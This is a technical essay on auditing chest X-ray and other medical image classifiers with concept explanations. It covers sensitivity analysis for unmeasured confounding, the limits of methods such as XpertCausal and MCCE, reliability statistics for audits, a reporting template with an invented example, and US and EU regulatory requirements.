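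*Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* proposes XpertCausal, which first predicts 11 concepts from an image, such as "enlarged heart" or "opacities", and then uses them to predict six labels, such as pneumonia or heart failure. One radiologist filled in a table that says whether each concept has a strong, weak or no association with each label. The model assumes that diseases cause findings. For a concept k and the set of diseases present, it calculates

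P(concept k present) = 1 − (1 − λₖ) · Π (1 − ηⱼₖ)

The product runs over the diseases j that are present, ηⱼₖ is the strength with which disease j produces concept k, and λₖ allows for findings that no listed disease explains. The model uses Bayes' rule to infer the diseases from the predicted concepts. It learns the strengths from data only where the radiologist's table has an entry and keeps the rest at zero.

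The paper evaluates what it calls graph faithfulness by comparing the learned strengths with the radiologist's table:

| Radiologist's entry | XpertCausal, average strength | Same model without the table |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Weak | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| None | 0.00 | 0.09 |

XpertCausal agrees with the table better than the comparison model does, but it was built from the table, so its score in the last row had to be 0. Its strong and weak associations also started from the radiologist's values, while the comparison model started with equal strengths everywhere. The result shows that the constraint worked, but not whether the model reads X-rays the way a radiologist does.

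The comparison model is arguably more informative. It learned a strength of 0.46 between a collapsed lung and the concept "unremarkable", which makes no clinical sense. This may be because the concept labels come from phrases in radiology reports, and a report can call the heart unremarkable while describing a collapsed lung. An auditor would want to know about such a problem, and forbidding the association removes it from the table of strengths without changing the labels.

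The paper's other test counts how many concepts from the radiologist's report appear among the model's top few concepts. XpertCausal did best when the explanation was limited to a few concepts, which makes it useful as a summary of the likely report. But the score measures how well the explanation matches what a person wrote about the image, so it doesn't measure which concepts change the model's output.

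The network that predicts the concepts could learn to output "absent lung markings" whenever an image shows a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. XpertCausal would then diagnose a collapsed lung and give absent lung markings as the reason. The radiologist would agree, the report would include the same finding, and the strengths would match the table exactly. But a patient with a collapsed lung and no drain yet, who needs the diagnosis most, could get a low score.

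XpertCausal's last step is transparent, so anyone can work out how much each predicted concept contributed to the diagnosis. It also predicted the diagnoses better than an ordinary network, scoring 0.80 against 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients. The weak point is the step from the image to the concepts, which the table doesn't constrain. On the same scale, that step scored 0.80 on average and only 0.72 for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

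Clinicians are more useful when they disagree with an explanation than when they agree with it. A doctor who objects that "unremarkable" can't be a sign of a collapsed lung has found something to investigate, although the model may occasionally be right about a sign that doctors don't use. Before anyone runs the model, clinicians can also name concepts that should have no effect, which the auditor can then test on shifted data or at another hospital.

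## How much an unmeasured confounder could change the result

Balanced samples, matched test sets and independence tests only work if someone has recorded the right variables. If a confounder may be missing, the auditor can't calculate a concept's true effect but can do a sensitivity analysis. This means calculating how strong the missing variable would have to be to overturn the estimate, and then considering whether such a variable is plausible.

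### The bias from leaving out a concept

Suppose the auditor estimates a concept's effect with a linear regression. Y is the model's output, D the concept under study, X the other listed concepts and Z a concept that nobody listed. The auditor would like to run

Y = τD + βX + γZ + error

where τ is the effect of interest, provided that X and Z together include every confounder. Without Z, the regression gives a different coefficient, τ_res. To find the difference, subtract from Y, D and Z whatever X predicts linearly, and call the remainders Y′, D′ and Z′. Then

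τ_res = cov(D′, Y′) / var(D′)

Since Y′ = τD′ + γZ′ + error, and the error is uncorrelated with D′,

τ_res = τ + γ · cov(D′, Z′) / var(D′) = τ + γδ

The omitted-variable bias is therefore γδ, where γ is how much the output changes with Z when the listed concepts stay the same, and δ is how much Z differs between images with and without the concept. In the ruler example, γ is 0.8 and δ is 0.6, which gives the false effect of 0.48.

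The same formula applies to labelling errors. If 10% of the darkness labels are wrong, lesions with the same label still differ in true darkness by 0.28 between the two ruler groups. Multiplying 0.28 by 0.8 gives the false effect of 0.22.

An image model's output depends only on the image, so an unmeasured variable, such as a patient's income, can bias the estimate only if it is associated with something visible in the image.

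### The robustness value

It is hard to guess γ and δ for a variable that nobody has named. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, replace them with two shares that run from 0 to 1. R²_Y is the share of the output's remaining variance that Z explains once D and X have explained what they can. R²_D is the share of the concept's remaining variance that Z explains after X. The bias is then

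|bias| = se · √df · √( R²_Y · R²_D / (1 − R²_D) )

where se is the standard error of τ_res and df is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of images minus the number of coefficients. The estimate itself is t times se, so the bias cancels it completely when

R²_Y · R²_D / (1 − R²_D) = t²/df = f²

The robustness value (RV) is the strength at which this happens if Z is equally strong on both sides. Setting both shares to RV gives RV² = f²(1 − RV), and the positive solution is

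RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

Take an estimate with t = 5 and df = 1000. Then f² = 25/1000 = 0.025 and RV ≈ 0.146. A confounder that explains 14.6% of the remaining variance of both the concept and the output would bring the estimate to zero. Other changes need other strengths:

| Change in the result | Share of the concept's variance | Share of the output's variance |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate falls by half | 7.6% | 7.6% |
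| 95% confidence interval reaches zero | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Estimate falls to zero | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Estimate falls to zero, weaker link to the output | 33.3% | 5% |
| Estimate falls to zero, strongest possible link to the output | 2.4% | 100% |

The last row matters more for audits than for most other research. In a study of patients, part of the outcome's remaining variance is chance, so a confounder that explains all of it is implausible. An image classifier normally gives the same output for the same image, so the variance that the regression leaves unexplained comes from other features of the image, labelling errors or nonlinear relationships. The missing features together might explain most of that variance, and then even a weak association with the concept would be enough to change the result.

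*sensemakr*, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett's guide to software for these calculations, shows that the formula for one confounder also covers the worst case for several acting together, even nonlinearly. The coefficient still comes from a linear model, which may summarise a neural network poorly. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that later work has extended the approach to models without a fixed form.

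A small P value does not mean that a result is robust to unmeasured confounding. An estimate with t = 5 from 100,000 images has a robustness value of only 1.6%, because the large sample made a tiny effect significant.

### Comparing it with a scanner

Whether 14.6% is a lot depends on which variables might be missing. Comparing the missing variable with a measured one can give a sense of scale. Suppose the audit images come from two scanners, and the scanner explains 10% of the remaining variance of both the concept and the output.

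Under Cinelli and Hazlett's formal bound, an unmeasured confounder as strong as the scanner could remove up to 83% of the estimate. Entering the scanner's 10% in the bias formula for both the concept and the output gives 67%, but Cinelli and Hazlett warn that this shortcut is misleading. The regression already includes the scanner, so an equally strong confounder would explain 10/90 = 11.1% of the concept's remaining variance. The scanner's measured link to the output is also distorted, because the regression that measures it leaves out the confounder. The formal bound allows for both problems and puts the confounder's share of the output's variance at up to 13.9%. A confounder that explained 1.2 times as much variance as the scanner in both the concept and the output could remove the whole effect.

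The arithmetic can't show whether such a confounder exists. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) repeats a common warning that the bias from observed variables need not indicate the bias from unobserved ones. An auditor has to argue, from knowledge of how the hospital takes its images, that no unmeasured confounder is likely to matter more than the scanner does.

This argument is difficult to make for brain scans. *Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Unobserved Confounding* (2020) cites analyses of 17 neuroimaging studies in which considerable bias remained after adjustment for age, sex and scanner type. The comparison can also be too pessimistic. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026), the strength of one observed feature exceeded the robustness value. But the parts of that feature that affected the outcome were only weakly related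 to the parts that affected the treatment, so a similar missing variable would bias the estimate less than in the worst case.

If a concept is the same for every image from a hospital, as a printed marker might be, a thousand images from ten hospitals provide only ten independent cases for judging it. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) adapts the robustness value to this situation by using the average outcome of each group, here each hospital.

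### What ICON's unexplained 22% contains

ICON left 22% of the variation in predicted age unexplained, and any variation that a missing confounder explained would come from that 22%. If the estimate with a robustness value of 14.6% had come from that model, the confounder would have needed to explain only 14.6% of that 22%, or about 3% of the total variation in predicted age.

Rane and colleagues can't yet tell how much of the 22% comes from missing concepts and how much from nonlinear encoding of the listed ones, so the figure doesn't measure the amount of hidden confounding. For example, if predicted age rises slowly until 60 and faster afterwards, a straight line will leave some variation unexplained even though age is on the list. Labelling errors also contribute to the 22%.

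Missing concepts aren't necessarily shortcuts. The model predicts age with an R² of 0.75, so a linear fit on age leaves at most about 25% of the variation in its predictions unexplained. Most of the 22% is therefore part of the gap between predicted and actual age, which could reflect accelerated ageing, scanner differences or quirks of the network.

To start separating these sources, an auditor could predict the model's output from the same concepts with a more flexible method, such as a random forest, and test it on held-out people. If the unexplained share falls from 22% to 15%, at least 7 points came from nonlinear effects. The other 15 could still come from missing concepts, labelling errors or patterns the forest had too little data to learn.

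A small unexplained remainder would not by itself rule out an unmeasured confounder. Suppose every dark lesion had a ruler, no light one did, and nobody labelled darkness. If a model used only darkness, ICON would attribute 100% of its output to the ruler, leaving no remainder.

### MCCE and the missing concepts

Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, try to fill the gap with information from inside the model. They first show that leaving concepts out of a linear explanation can bias the coefficients of those that remain, which is the omitted-variable problem again. Their correction has three steps:

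1. Take the activations from the model's last hidden layer.
2. Subtract everything that the listed concepts predict linearly. The remainders serve as "pseudo-concepts".
3. Regress the model's output on the listed concepts and the pseudo-concepts together.

The method assumes that the activations contain all the necessary information about every concept, including unlisted ones. This is plausible for concepts the model uses, since it calculates its output from those activations.

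The trouble is in the second step. An omitted concept causes bias through the part of it that is correlated with the listed ones, and this is the part that the subtraction removes. With C for the table of listed concepts, P for the pseudo-concepts, y for the outputs, and b and p for their coefficients, least squares requires

CᵀC b + CᵀP p = Cᵀy

The subtraction makes CᵀP equal to 0, so adding the pseudo-concepts does not change b. In the ruler example, the ruler's coefficient would stay at 0.48 even if the activations recorded darkness perfectly.

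MCCE still did well in tests. Gao and Chen used the restaurant reviews in CEBaB and hid one or two of the four aspects from each explanation method. With two hidden, MCCE's average error was 1.02 for BERT and 0.82 for the newer Llama 3, compared with 1.29 and 0.95 for a regression on the listed concepts alone. A competing method did about as well (1.01 and 0.81), but it must be trained on human-edited texts.

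Better prediction may explain this improvement. MCCE estimates an effect by predicting the output after the change and subtracting the model's actual output for the original text. Pseudo-concepts help predict the output for that text, which reduces the error even if the concept's coefficient is as biased as before. Gao and Chen tested MCCE on only this one text dataset and say it needs further validation on other kinds of data. These results are not enough reason to rely on MCCE to remove confounding from an audit of medical images.

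*Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Unobserved Confounding* treats several brain measurements as possible causes and uses the correlations among them to estimate a substitute for the hidden confounder. This can work only if the confounder affects several of the measurements, because otherwise it doesn't make them correlated.

### The same images, different predicted effects

Generating counterfactual images instead of adjusting for concepts leaves the same uncertainty. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation Under Unobserved Confounding* (Chen, Ruan and Zhang, 2026) shows that several causal models can fit the same images but predict different results for an intervention.

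They first used pictures of the digits 0 and 1 on green or blue backgrounds, where a hidden variable influenced both digit and colour. How often would the background be blue if the experimenter set every digit to 1? The colours of the pictures that already show a 1 are known. For the rest, one can only assume that none would be blue, or that all would be. With X for the digit and Y = 1 for a blue background, this gives the Manski bounds:

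P(Y=1, X=1) ≤ P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) ≤ P(Y=1, X=1) + P(X=0)

The bounds were 0.42 to 0.88 for the digit 1 and 0.28 to 0.82 for the digit 0. The digit's effect on the colour could therefore be anything from −0.40 to 0.60. When concept and outcome are both yes/no variables, this range is always 1 wide and always includes zero, so the data can't establish even the direction of the effect without further assumptions.

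Their "causal bootstrap" looks for specific models within such a range. It trains an image generator that sorts images into hidden clusters, which stand in for the confounder. A training weight controls how uncertain the sorting is. Chen and colleagues retrain with different weights and check that each version still fits the observed data. These are the predicted shares of blue backgrounds:

| | Reference | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 10 | Weight 100 |
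|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit set to 0 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Digit set to 1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Effect of the digit | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The four versions disagree, but all underestimate the effect. On celebrity photographs, their estimates ranged from −0.06 to 0.02, while the reference was 0.13. The spread of predictions is evidence of ambiguity, but an auditor can't assume it contains the true effect. Chen and colleagues state that their procedure does not guarantee full coverage.

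In the chest X-ray experiment, the patient's age and the direction of the X-ray beam served as hidden confounders of pneumonia and the image. The experiment compared generators by FID, which measures how much two collections of images differ overall. A lower score here means that the generated images are closer to a collection without the confounding. The proposed generator averaged 283.57, compared with 354.97 for an ordinary VAE and 407.73 for an earlier causal generator. But FID does not measure whether the generator changed the right features when it added pneumonia, so this result is not evidence that its effects are accurate.

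An auditor could run a finished classifier on images from every version of the generator that fits the data. If a concept's effect is 0.3 with one version and 0 with another, the result depends on the choice of generator.

### A test for hidden confounding in brain scans

Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl (2020), in *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets*, give an example of how much recorded variables can miss. They combined 35,320 brain scans from 17 studies and trained a classifier to identify each scan's study from brain volumes and cortical thickness. It was correct for 71.5% of healthy participants, compared with 37.9% for a classifier given only age and sex.

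An earlier study, by Wachinger, Gutierrez Becker and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Confounding Bias in Neuroimaging Datasets with Causal Inference*, introduced a test for confounding that doesn't require anyone to name or measure the confounder. It fits two models to the same data. In the causal model, age and sex influence the volume of a brain structure. In the confounded model, a hidden variable influences all three. The test then compares how compactly each model describes the data:

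Δ = L(confounded) − L(causal)

L is the description length. A positive Δ favours the causal model, on the principle that the true process should give the simplest description.

The average Δ was highest for a study that had used a single dedicated scanner, which makes sense. It was zero or negative for five of the 15 datasets, which the researchers suggest is because these datasets combined scans from various sites and scanners. Their list of datasets fits this explanation poorly. One of the five came from a single site and two came from two sites each, while a dataset from 62 sites had a positive Δ. The five also had the fewest healthy participants, under 200 each, and Δ depends on the size of the dataset, according to the 2020 study. Small samples may therefore explain the zero and negative values just as well as confounding does.

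The 2020 study divides Δ by the number of participants. One of its experiments reverses the roles, treating brain volumes and sex as the causes and age as the outcome. After a statistical correction for differences between sites, Δ became positive for two datasets. The study interprets this as a causal relationship, but brain volumes can't cause a person's age. The test can show which of two equations describes the data more compactly, but a positive Δ is weak evidence of causation. The 2019 study warns that other modelling choices could lead to different conclusions.

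### Whether the true effect is out of reach

*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024), a survey that describes this test, states that quantitative evaluation is impossible with observational data because the true causal effects and their sizes are unknown. This is a fair objection to the brain-volume results, because nobody can change a person's age and scan them again.

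The remark doesn't apply in the same way to a model that an auditor can run, because the auditor can measure the effect of a pasted ruler or a colour shift. It still partly applies to sex in a brain scan, because the auditor can calculate the model's output for any proposed counterfactual scan but can't confirm that the person would have had that scan if their sex had been different.

An auditor could also test the sensitivity analysis by pasting rulers mostly beside dark lesions, the design suggested earlier for testing explanation methods, and leaving darkness off the concept list. The exact bias is then the regression's estimate of the ruler's effect minus the measured effect. The auditor can check whether a comparison with a listed variable, such as the camera or body site, would have allowed for a bias that large. If not, there is little reason to trust the same comparison for concepts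 that nobody can edit.

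## Deciding whether a method is reliable enough for a given use

How reliable an explanation method needs to be depends on what people do with its results. A researcher looking for ideas can tolerate many wrong leads, but a hospital that withdraws a good model because of one wrong explanation loses a working tool.

People use concept explanations to suggest hypotheses, to help decide whether to release or withdraw a model, and to show a clinician why a model made a particular prediction. The criteria below are proposals and do not come from a regulator or a published standard.

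| Result | Suggesting hypotheses | Release or withdrawal | Explaining one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects known reliance | Needed, including for diffuse artefacts | Needed, with a lower bound on the detection rate | Needed, image by image |
| Few false alarms at zero reliance | Useful, because it saves follow-up work | Needed, with an upper bound on the rate | Needed, including on images that contain the concept |
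| Scores rise with reliance | Useful for ranking | Needed if the decision depends on the effect's size | Needed |
| Agrees with edits | Check each candidate afterwards | Needed, especially for the concept behind the decision | Needed for individual images |
| Predicts failure at another site | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Users make better decisions | Not needed | Useful | Needed |

When auditors use a method to generate hypotheses, its ability to detect shortcuts matters most. A wrong lead creates some follow-up work, but nobody will investigate a shortcut that the method missed. Errors in the estimated size of an effect do little harm, as long as the auditor measures the effect before acting on it.

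A decision to withdraw a model needs evidence about the concept in question as well as the method's general record. If the complaint is that a skin classifier uses rulers, someone should add rulers to images and measure how much its predictions change. If nobody can edit the concept, the decision has to rely on adjustment, a sensitivity analysis and checks at new hospitals.

Releasing a model because the method found nothing requires just as much care. Suppose 30% of similar models have a serious shortcut, and the method detects 60% of these and raises a false alarm for 10% of the others. If it finds nothing, the chance of a serious shortcut falls from 30% to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.63) = 16%, which few hospitals would consider safe.

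An explanation of a single prediction has to be right for that patient, so good average accuracy is not enough. Clinicians also have to make better decisions with the explanation than without it. The 200 people in the study said whether they would recommend a whole model, so the study does not show whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions about individual patients.

Measuring only the clinicians' accuracy can be misleading, because it can rise even as they accept more of the model's mistakes. Suppose a model makes a yes/no diagnosis and is right for 90 of 100 patients. Without explanations, clinicians accept 80% of its correct predictions and 40% of its wrong ones, so they decide correctly for 78 patients (72 correct predictions accepted and 6 wrong ones rejected). With explanations, they trust the model more and accept 95% of its correct predictions and 60% of its wrong ones. They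 then decide correctly for about 90 patients, but accept six wrong predictions instead of four.

Anything that made the clinicians more trusting could have had this effect, even a heatmap copied from another patient's X-ray. A study should therefore show one group such placebo explanations. It should also include enough wrong predictions to test whether the real explanations help clinicians reject them.

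### How many of the reported concepts are real

A method with good detection and false-alarm rates can still produce a list that is mostly wrong. Suppose a model uses 3 of 100 candidate concepts, and a method flags 90% of the concepts the model uses and 5% of those it doesn't. On average, the method reports 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 true concepts and 97 × 0.05 = 4.85 false ones, so about 36% of its reports are right.

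The share depends on how many candidates there are and how many of them the model uses:

| Candidates | Concepts the model uses | False-alarm rate | True reports | False reports | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 5% | 2.7 | 4.9 | 36% |
| 100 | 3 | 1% | 2.7 | 1.0 | 74% |
| 100 | 10 | 5% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 5% | 2.7 | 49.9 | 5% |

A rate of 36% is quite good for suggesting hypotheses, since an auditor who tests all seven or eight reports will probably find two or three real shortcuts. It is far too low for deciding to withdraw a model without testing the reports first.

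A second test helps a great deal if its errors differ from those of the first. If an edit test also confirms 90% of the real concepts and 5% of the false ones, 2.4 true reports and 0.2 false ones remain, so about 91% of the remaining reports are correct. But if the second test is a regression on the same images, the same correlations may bias it, and most of the false reports could pass.

Calculating these rates also requires defining when a model "uses" a concept, such as when the causal concept effect is at least 0.05. With a lower threshold, some false alarms would count as correct reports of very small effects.

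### How many clean models a test needs

Suppose auditors try a method on 10 clean models, with one chosen artefact for each, and it never flags the artefact. If its true false-alarm rate is p and the models are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

A method that raises no false alarms on 10 models may therefore still have a false-alarm rate of up to 26%. To bring the bound below 5%, it must raise no false alarms on 59 models, or only one on 93. The same arithmetic applies to detection, so a method that finds the artefact in 10 out of 10 affected models may still miss it in up to 26% of cases.

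Models trained on the same data are not independent, because they are exposed to the same accidental correlations and often share an architecture and starting weights. If a method wrongly flags a tag in one of them because tags accompany some feature that the model uses, it will probably flag the tag in the others too. In the extreme case where the result is the same for every model from an archive, 10 models count as one, and the upper bound is 95%.

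Training more networks from different random starts does not solve this problem, because it only measures how much the result varies between runs. The result also depends on the audit dataset when every model is tested on the same one, because correlations in that data affect how often probes and CAVs raise false alarms on clean models. A better test varies the archive, the artefact and the audit dataset.

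Few research groups can assemble 59 clean models that are nearly independent. Groups with fewer can still report the upper bound from the models they have and how many different archives those models came from.

### A reporting template

A reader can judge an audit only if the report states what the auditors claimed, what they assumed and which tests failed. This template includes an invented audit of a chest X-ray model that detects collapsed lungs:

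| Item | What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Concept, direction, size, model version and type of image | Adding a chest drain to an X-ray without one raises version 2.3's score by 0.21 on average (95% interval 0.17 to 0.25) |
| Concept list and its source | Every concept tested and who or what suggested it | 40 concepts: 25 from three radiologists, 10 from a word screen, 5 from hospital records |
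| Audit dataset | Origin, size, exclusions and quality of labels | 2,400 X-rays, one per patient, from two hospitals that supplied no training images; 90 others excluded for missing labels; two annotators agreed on drains in 98% of images |
| Assumptions | What has to be true for the claim to hold | Pasted drains affect the model as real ones do; for concepts nobody can edit, the list includes every important confounder |
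| Tests passed | Result and criterion, with the date of the test plan | The method's scores rose with planted reliance; at a third hospital, the model found 184 of 200 collapsed lungs with a drain (92%) and 42 of 80 without (53%), against predictions of over 85% and under 70% |
| Tests failed | The same details, including failures that seem minor | The method put the drain's effect at 0.27, which is 0.06 too high; it flagged a planted tag in 1 of 12 clean models |
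| Remaining sensitivity | How strong a missing confounder would have to be | For portable X-ray machines, the estimated effect is 0.08 and the robustness value is 7.9%; a confounder as strong as the hospital department could reduce the effect to about 0.05 |
| When the result lapses | Changes that require a new audit | A new model version, drain type or X-ray machine; use on children; otherwise after 12 months |

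The failed tests make the estimates in the other rows less trustworthy. Nobody can edit an X-ray to show what a portable machine would have produced, so the estimated effect of 0.08 relies on the explanation method alone. The method was off by 0.06 for drains, where the auditors could check it, so the 0.08 could be mostly error. This audit would therefore not justify any action about portable machines.

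The claim about drains is much stronger because the auditors measured the effect by editing images. The result at the third hospital supports this claim, but patients without a drain may have smaller collapses that are harder for any model to detect. A model that ignores drains could therefore show some of the gap between 92% and 53%.

One false alarm on 12 clean models gives an upper bound of 34% on the false-alarm rate, even if the models are independent. If all 12 were trained on the same archive, the uncertainty is greater, and the report should mention that.

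An explanation method that works only on images with clean edits can look better than it is, because the difficult images it excludes are easy to overlook. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes a similar problem with two imaginary skin-disease apps that use the same diagnostic model. One app appears more accurate because it rejects more photographs as low quality, and many of those are actually difficult cases. The FDA suggests recalculating performance as if the model had failed on every rejected image, and auditors can do the same for explanations.

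The report needs the version number because a medical model can change after approval. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a final guidance, covers plans in which manufacturers describe future changes in advance. Once the FDA authorises a plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Retraining under a plan could remove the model's reliance on drains or introduce a different shortcut, so the audit applies only to the version tested, even though the product keeps its name.

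### What US and EU rules ask for

In the United States, the main recommendations on explanations are still a draft. The FDA's priorities for fiscal year 2027, published on 1 October 2026, include finalising the January 2025 draft on AI devices (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

Neither the draft nor a final version would be legally binding, although the laws it refers to are. Manufacturers must, for example, provide labelling with adequate directions for use. FDA regards clear information about the model and its performance as one way to do this.

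Most of FDA's recommendations on validation concern performance. Test images should generally come from different sites than the development images, and three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. FDA wants manufacturers to fix the analysis plan beforehand, report confidence intervals, and break results down by patient group, site and equipment.

The FDA warns that poorly designed or validated explanation tools could "significantly mislead users". It therefore says manufacturers should "develop and validate explainability metrics and visualizations through appropriate testing". The passage does not mention faithfulness or specify what the tests should measure.

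The passage does refer to validation for the target user group, which suggests testing whether clinicians understand the display. A manufacturer could show that radiologists read a heatmap as intended without showing that the highlighted area affects the model's output. The agency's reviewers could still ask for evidence of faithfulness as part of "appropriate testing", but manufacturers cannot tell from the passage whether the reviewers will.

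The FDA reports that appropriate transparency information can more than double people's willingness to use a device. Willingness is a poor measure of an explanation's value, because an explanation showing that a model relies on chest drains should make people less willing to use it.

US law comes closer to requiring reasons in its exemption for some decision-support software, though the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the condition that health professionals must be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers meet this condition by stating the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and how they built and validated the algorithm. This information wouldn't show which features led to a particular recommendation.

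In the EU, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will apply to most AI medical devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) considers this settled by a political agreement of 7 May 2026 on amendments to the Act. According to IntuitionLabs' *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026), the enacted rules apply from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, which includes medical devices. Manufacturers will also have to follow the medical device regulations, according to the industry association MedTech Europe (*News AI Digital Health Newsletter*, 2026).

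The rules could change before 2028. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026) describes a separate proposal from December 2025 that might exempt medical devices from the high-risk requirements.

Article 13 of the Act requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. The instructions must also describe, where applicable, a system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Neither article explicitly requires evidence that an explanation is faithful.

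Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions. This right covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage, but not devices that are high-risk only under Annex I. The explanation concerns the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so Article 86 does not set a test of faithfulness either.

### Performance tests instead of explanations

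The emphasis on performance is easy to defend because patients benefit from correct diagnoses, and a test at several hospitals measures those directly. The test doesn't require a list of concepts, so it can expose a shortcut that nobody has named, provided the shortcut fails at one of the hospitals. It also avoids relying on explanation methods with uncertain error rates. Similarly, doctors could see that aspirin worked and prescribed it for decades before anyone knew its mechanism.

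US regulators may extend this approach to generative AI. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises an FDA discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, which proposes a "competency assessment" modelled on physician training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The discussion paper sets no requirements, and the FDA is accepting comments until 19 October.

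Performance tests can fail to reveal a shortcut that works at every hospital in the test. In the invented audit, the model found 226 of the third hospital's 280 collapsed lungs, or 81%. Hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so the model would also find about 81% at other sites with a similar mix of patients. The results would look stable even though the model missed almost half of the patients who still needed a drain.

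Breaking performance results down by patient group works only if somebody thinks to separate patients with drains from those without. The groups that FDA gives as examples include sex, age, disease severity, site and equipment, but not drains. A concept explanation could suggest this comparison, even if it were too unreliable to settle anything by itself.

Testing at only a few sites can also easily miss failures. If a shortcut makes a model fail at one hospital in ten, a test at three randomly chosen hospitals will miss the failure 73% of the time. A 95% chance of including an affected hospital requires testing at 29. The comparison with physicians is weakest here because every copy of a model has the same shortcut, while doctors differ in the mistakes they make.

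Performance at other sites should still matter most when deciding whether to release a model, because a convincing explanation cannot make up for poor results at a new hospital, and good results there are valuable even if unexplained. Explanations are most useful for choosing which patient groups, hospitals and edits to test next. An explanation involving drains is worth following up even if such explanations are wrong half the time, because checking it requires only a list of which patients had a drain.
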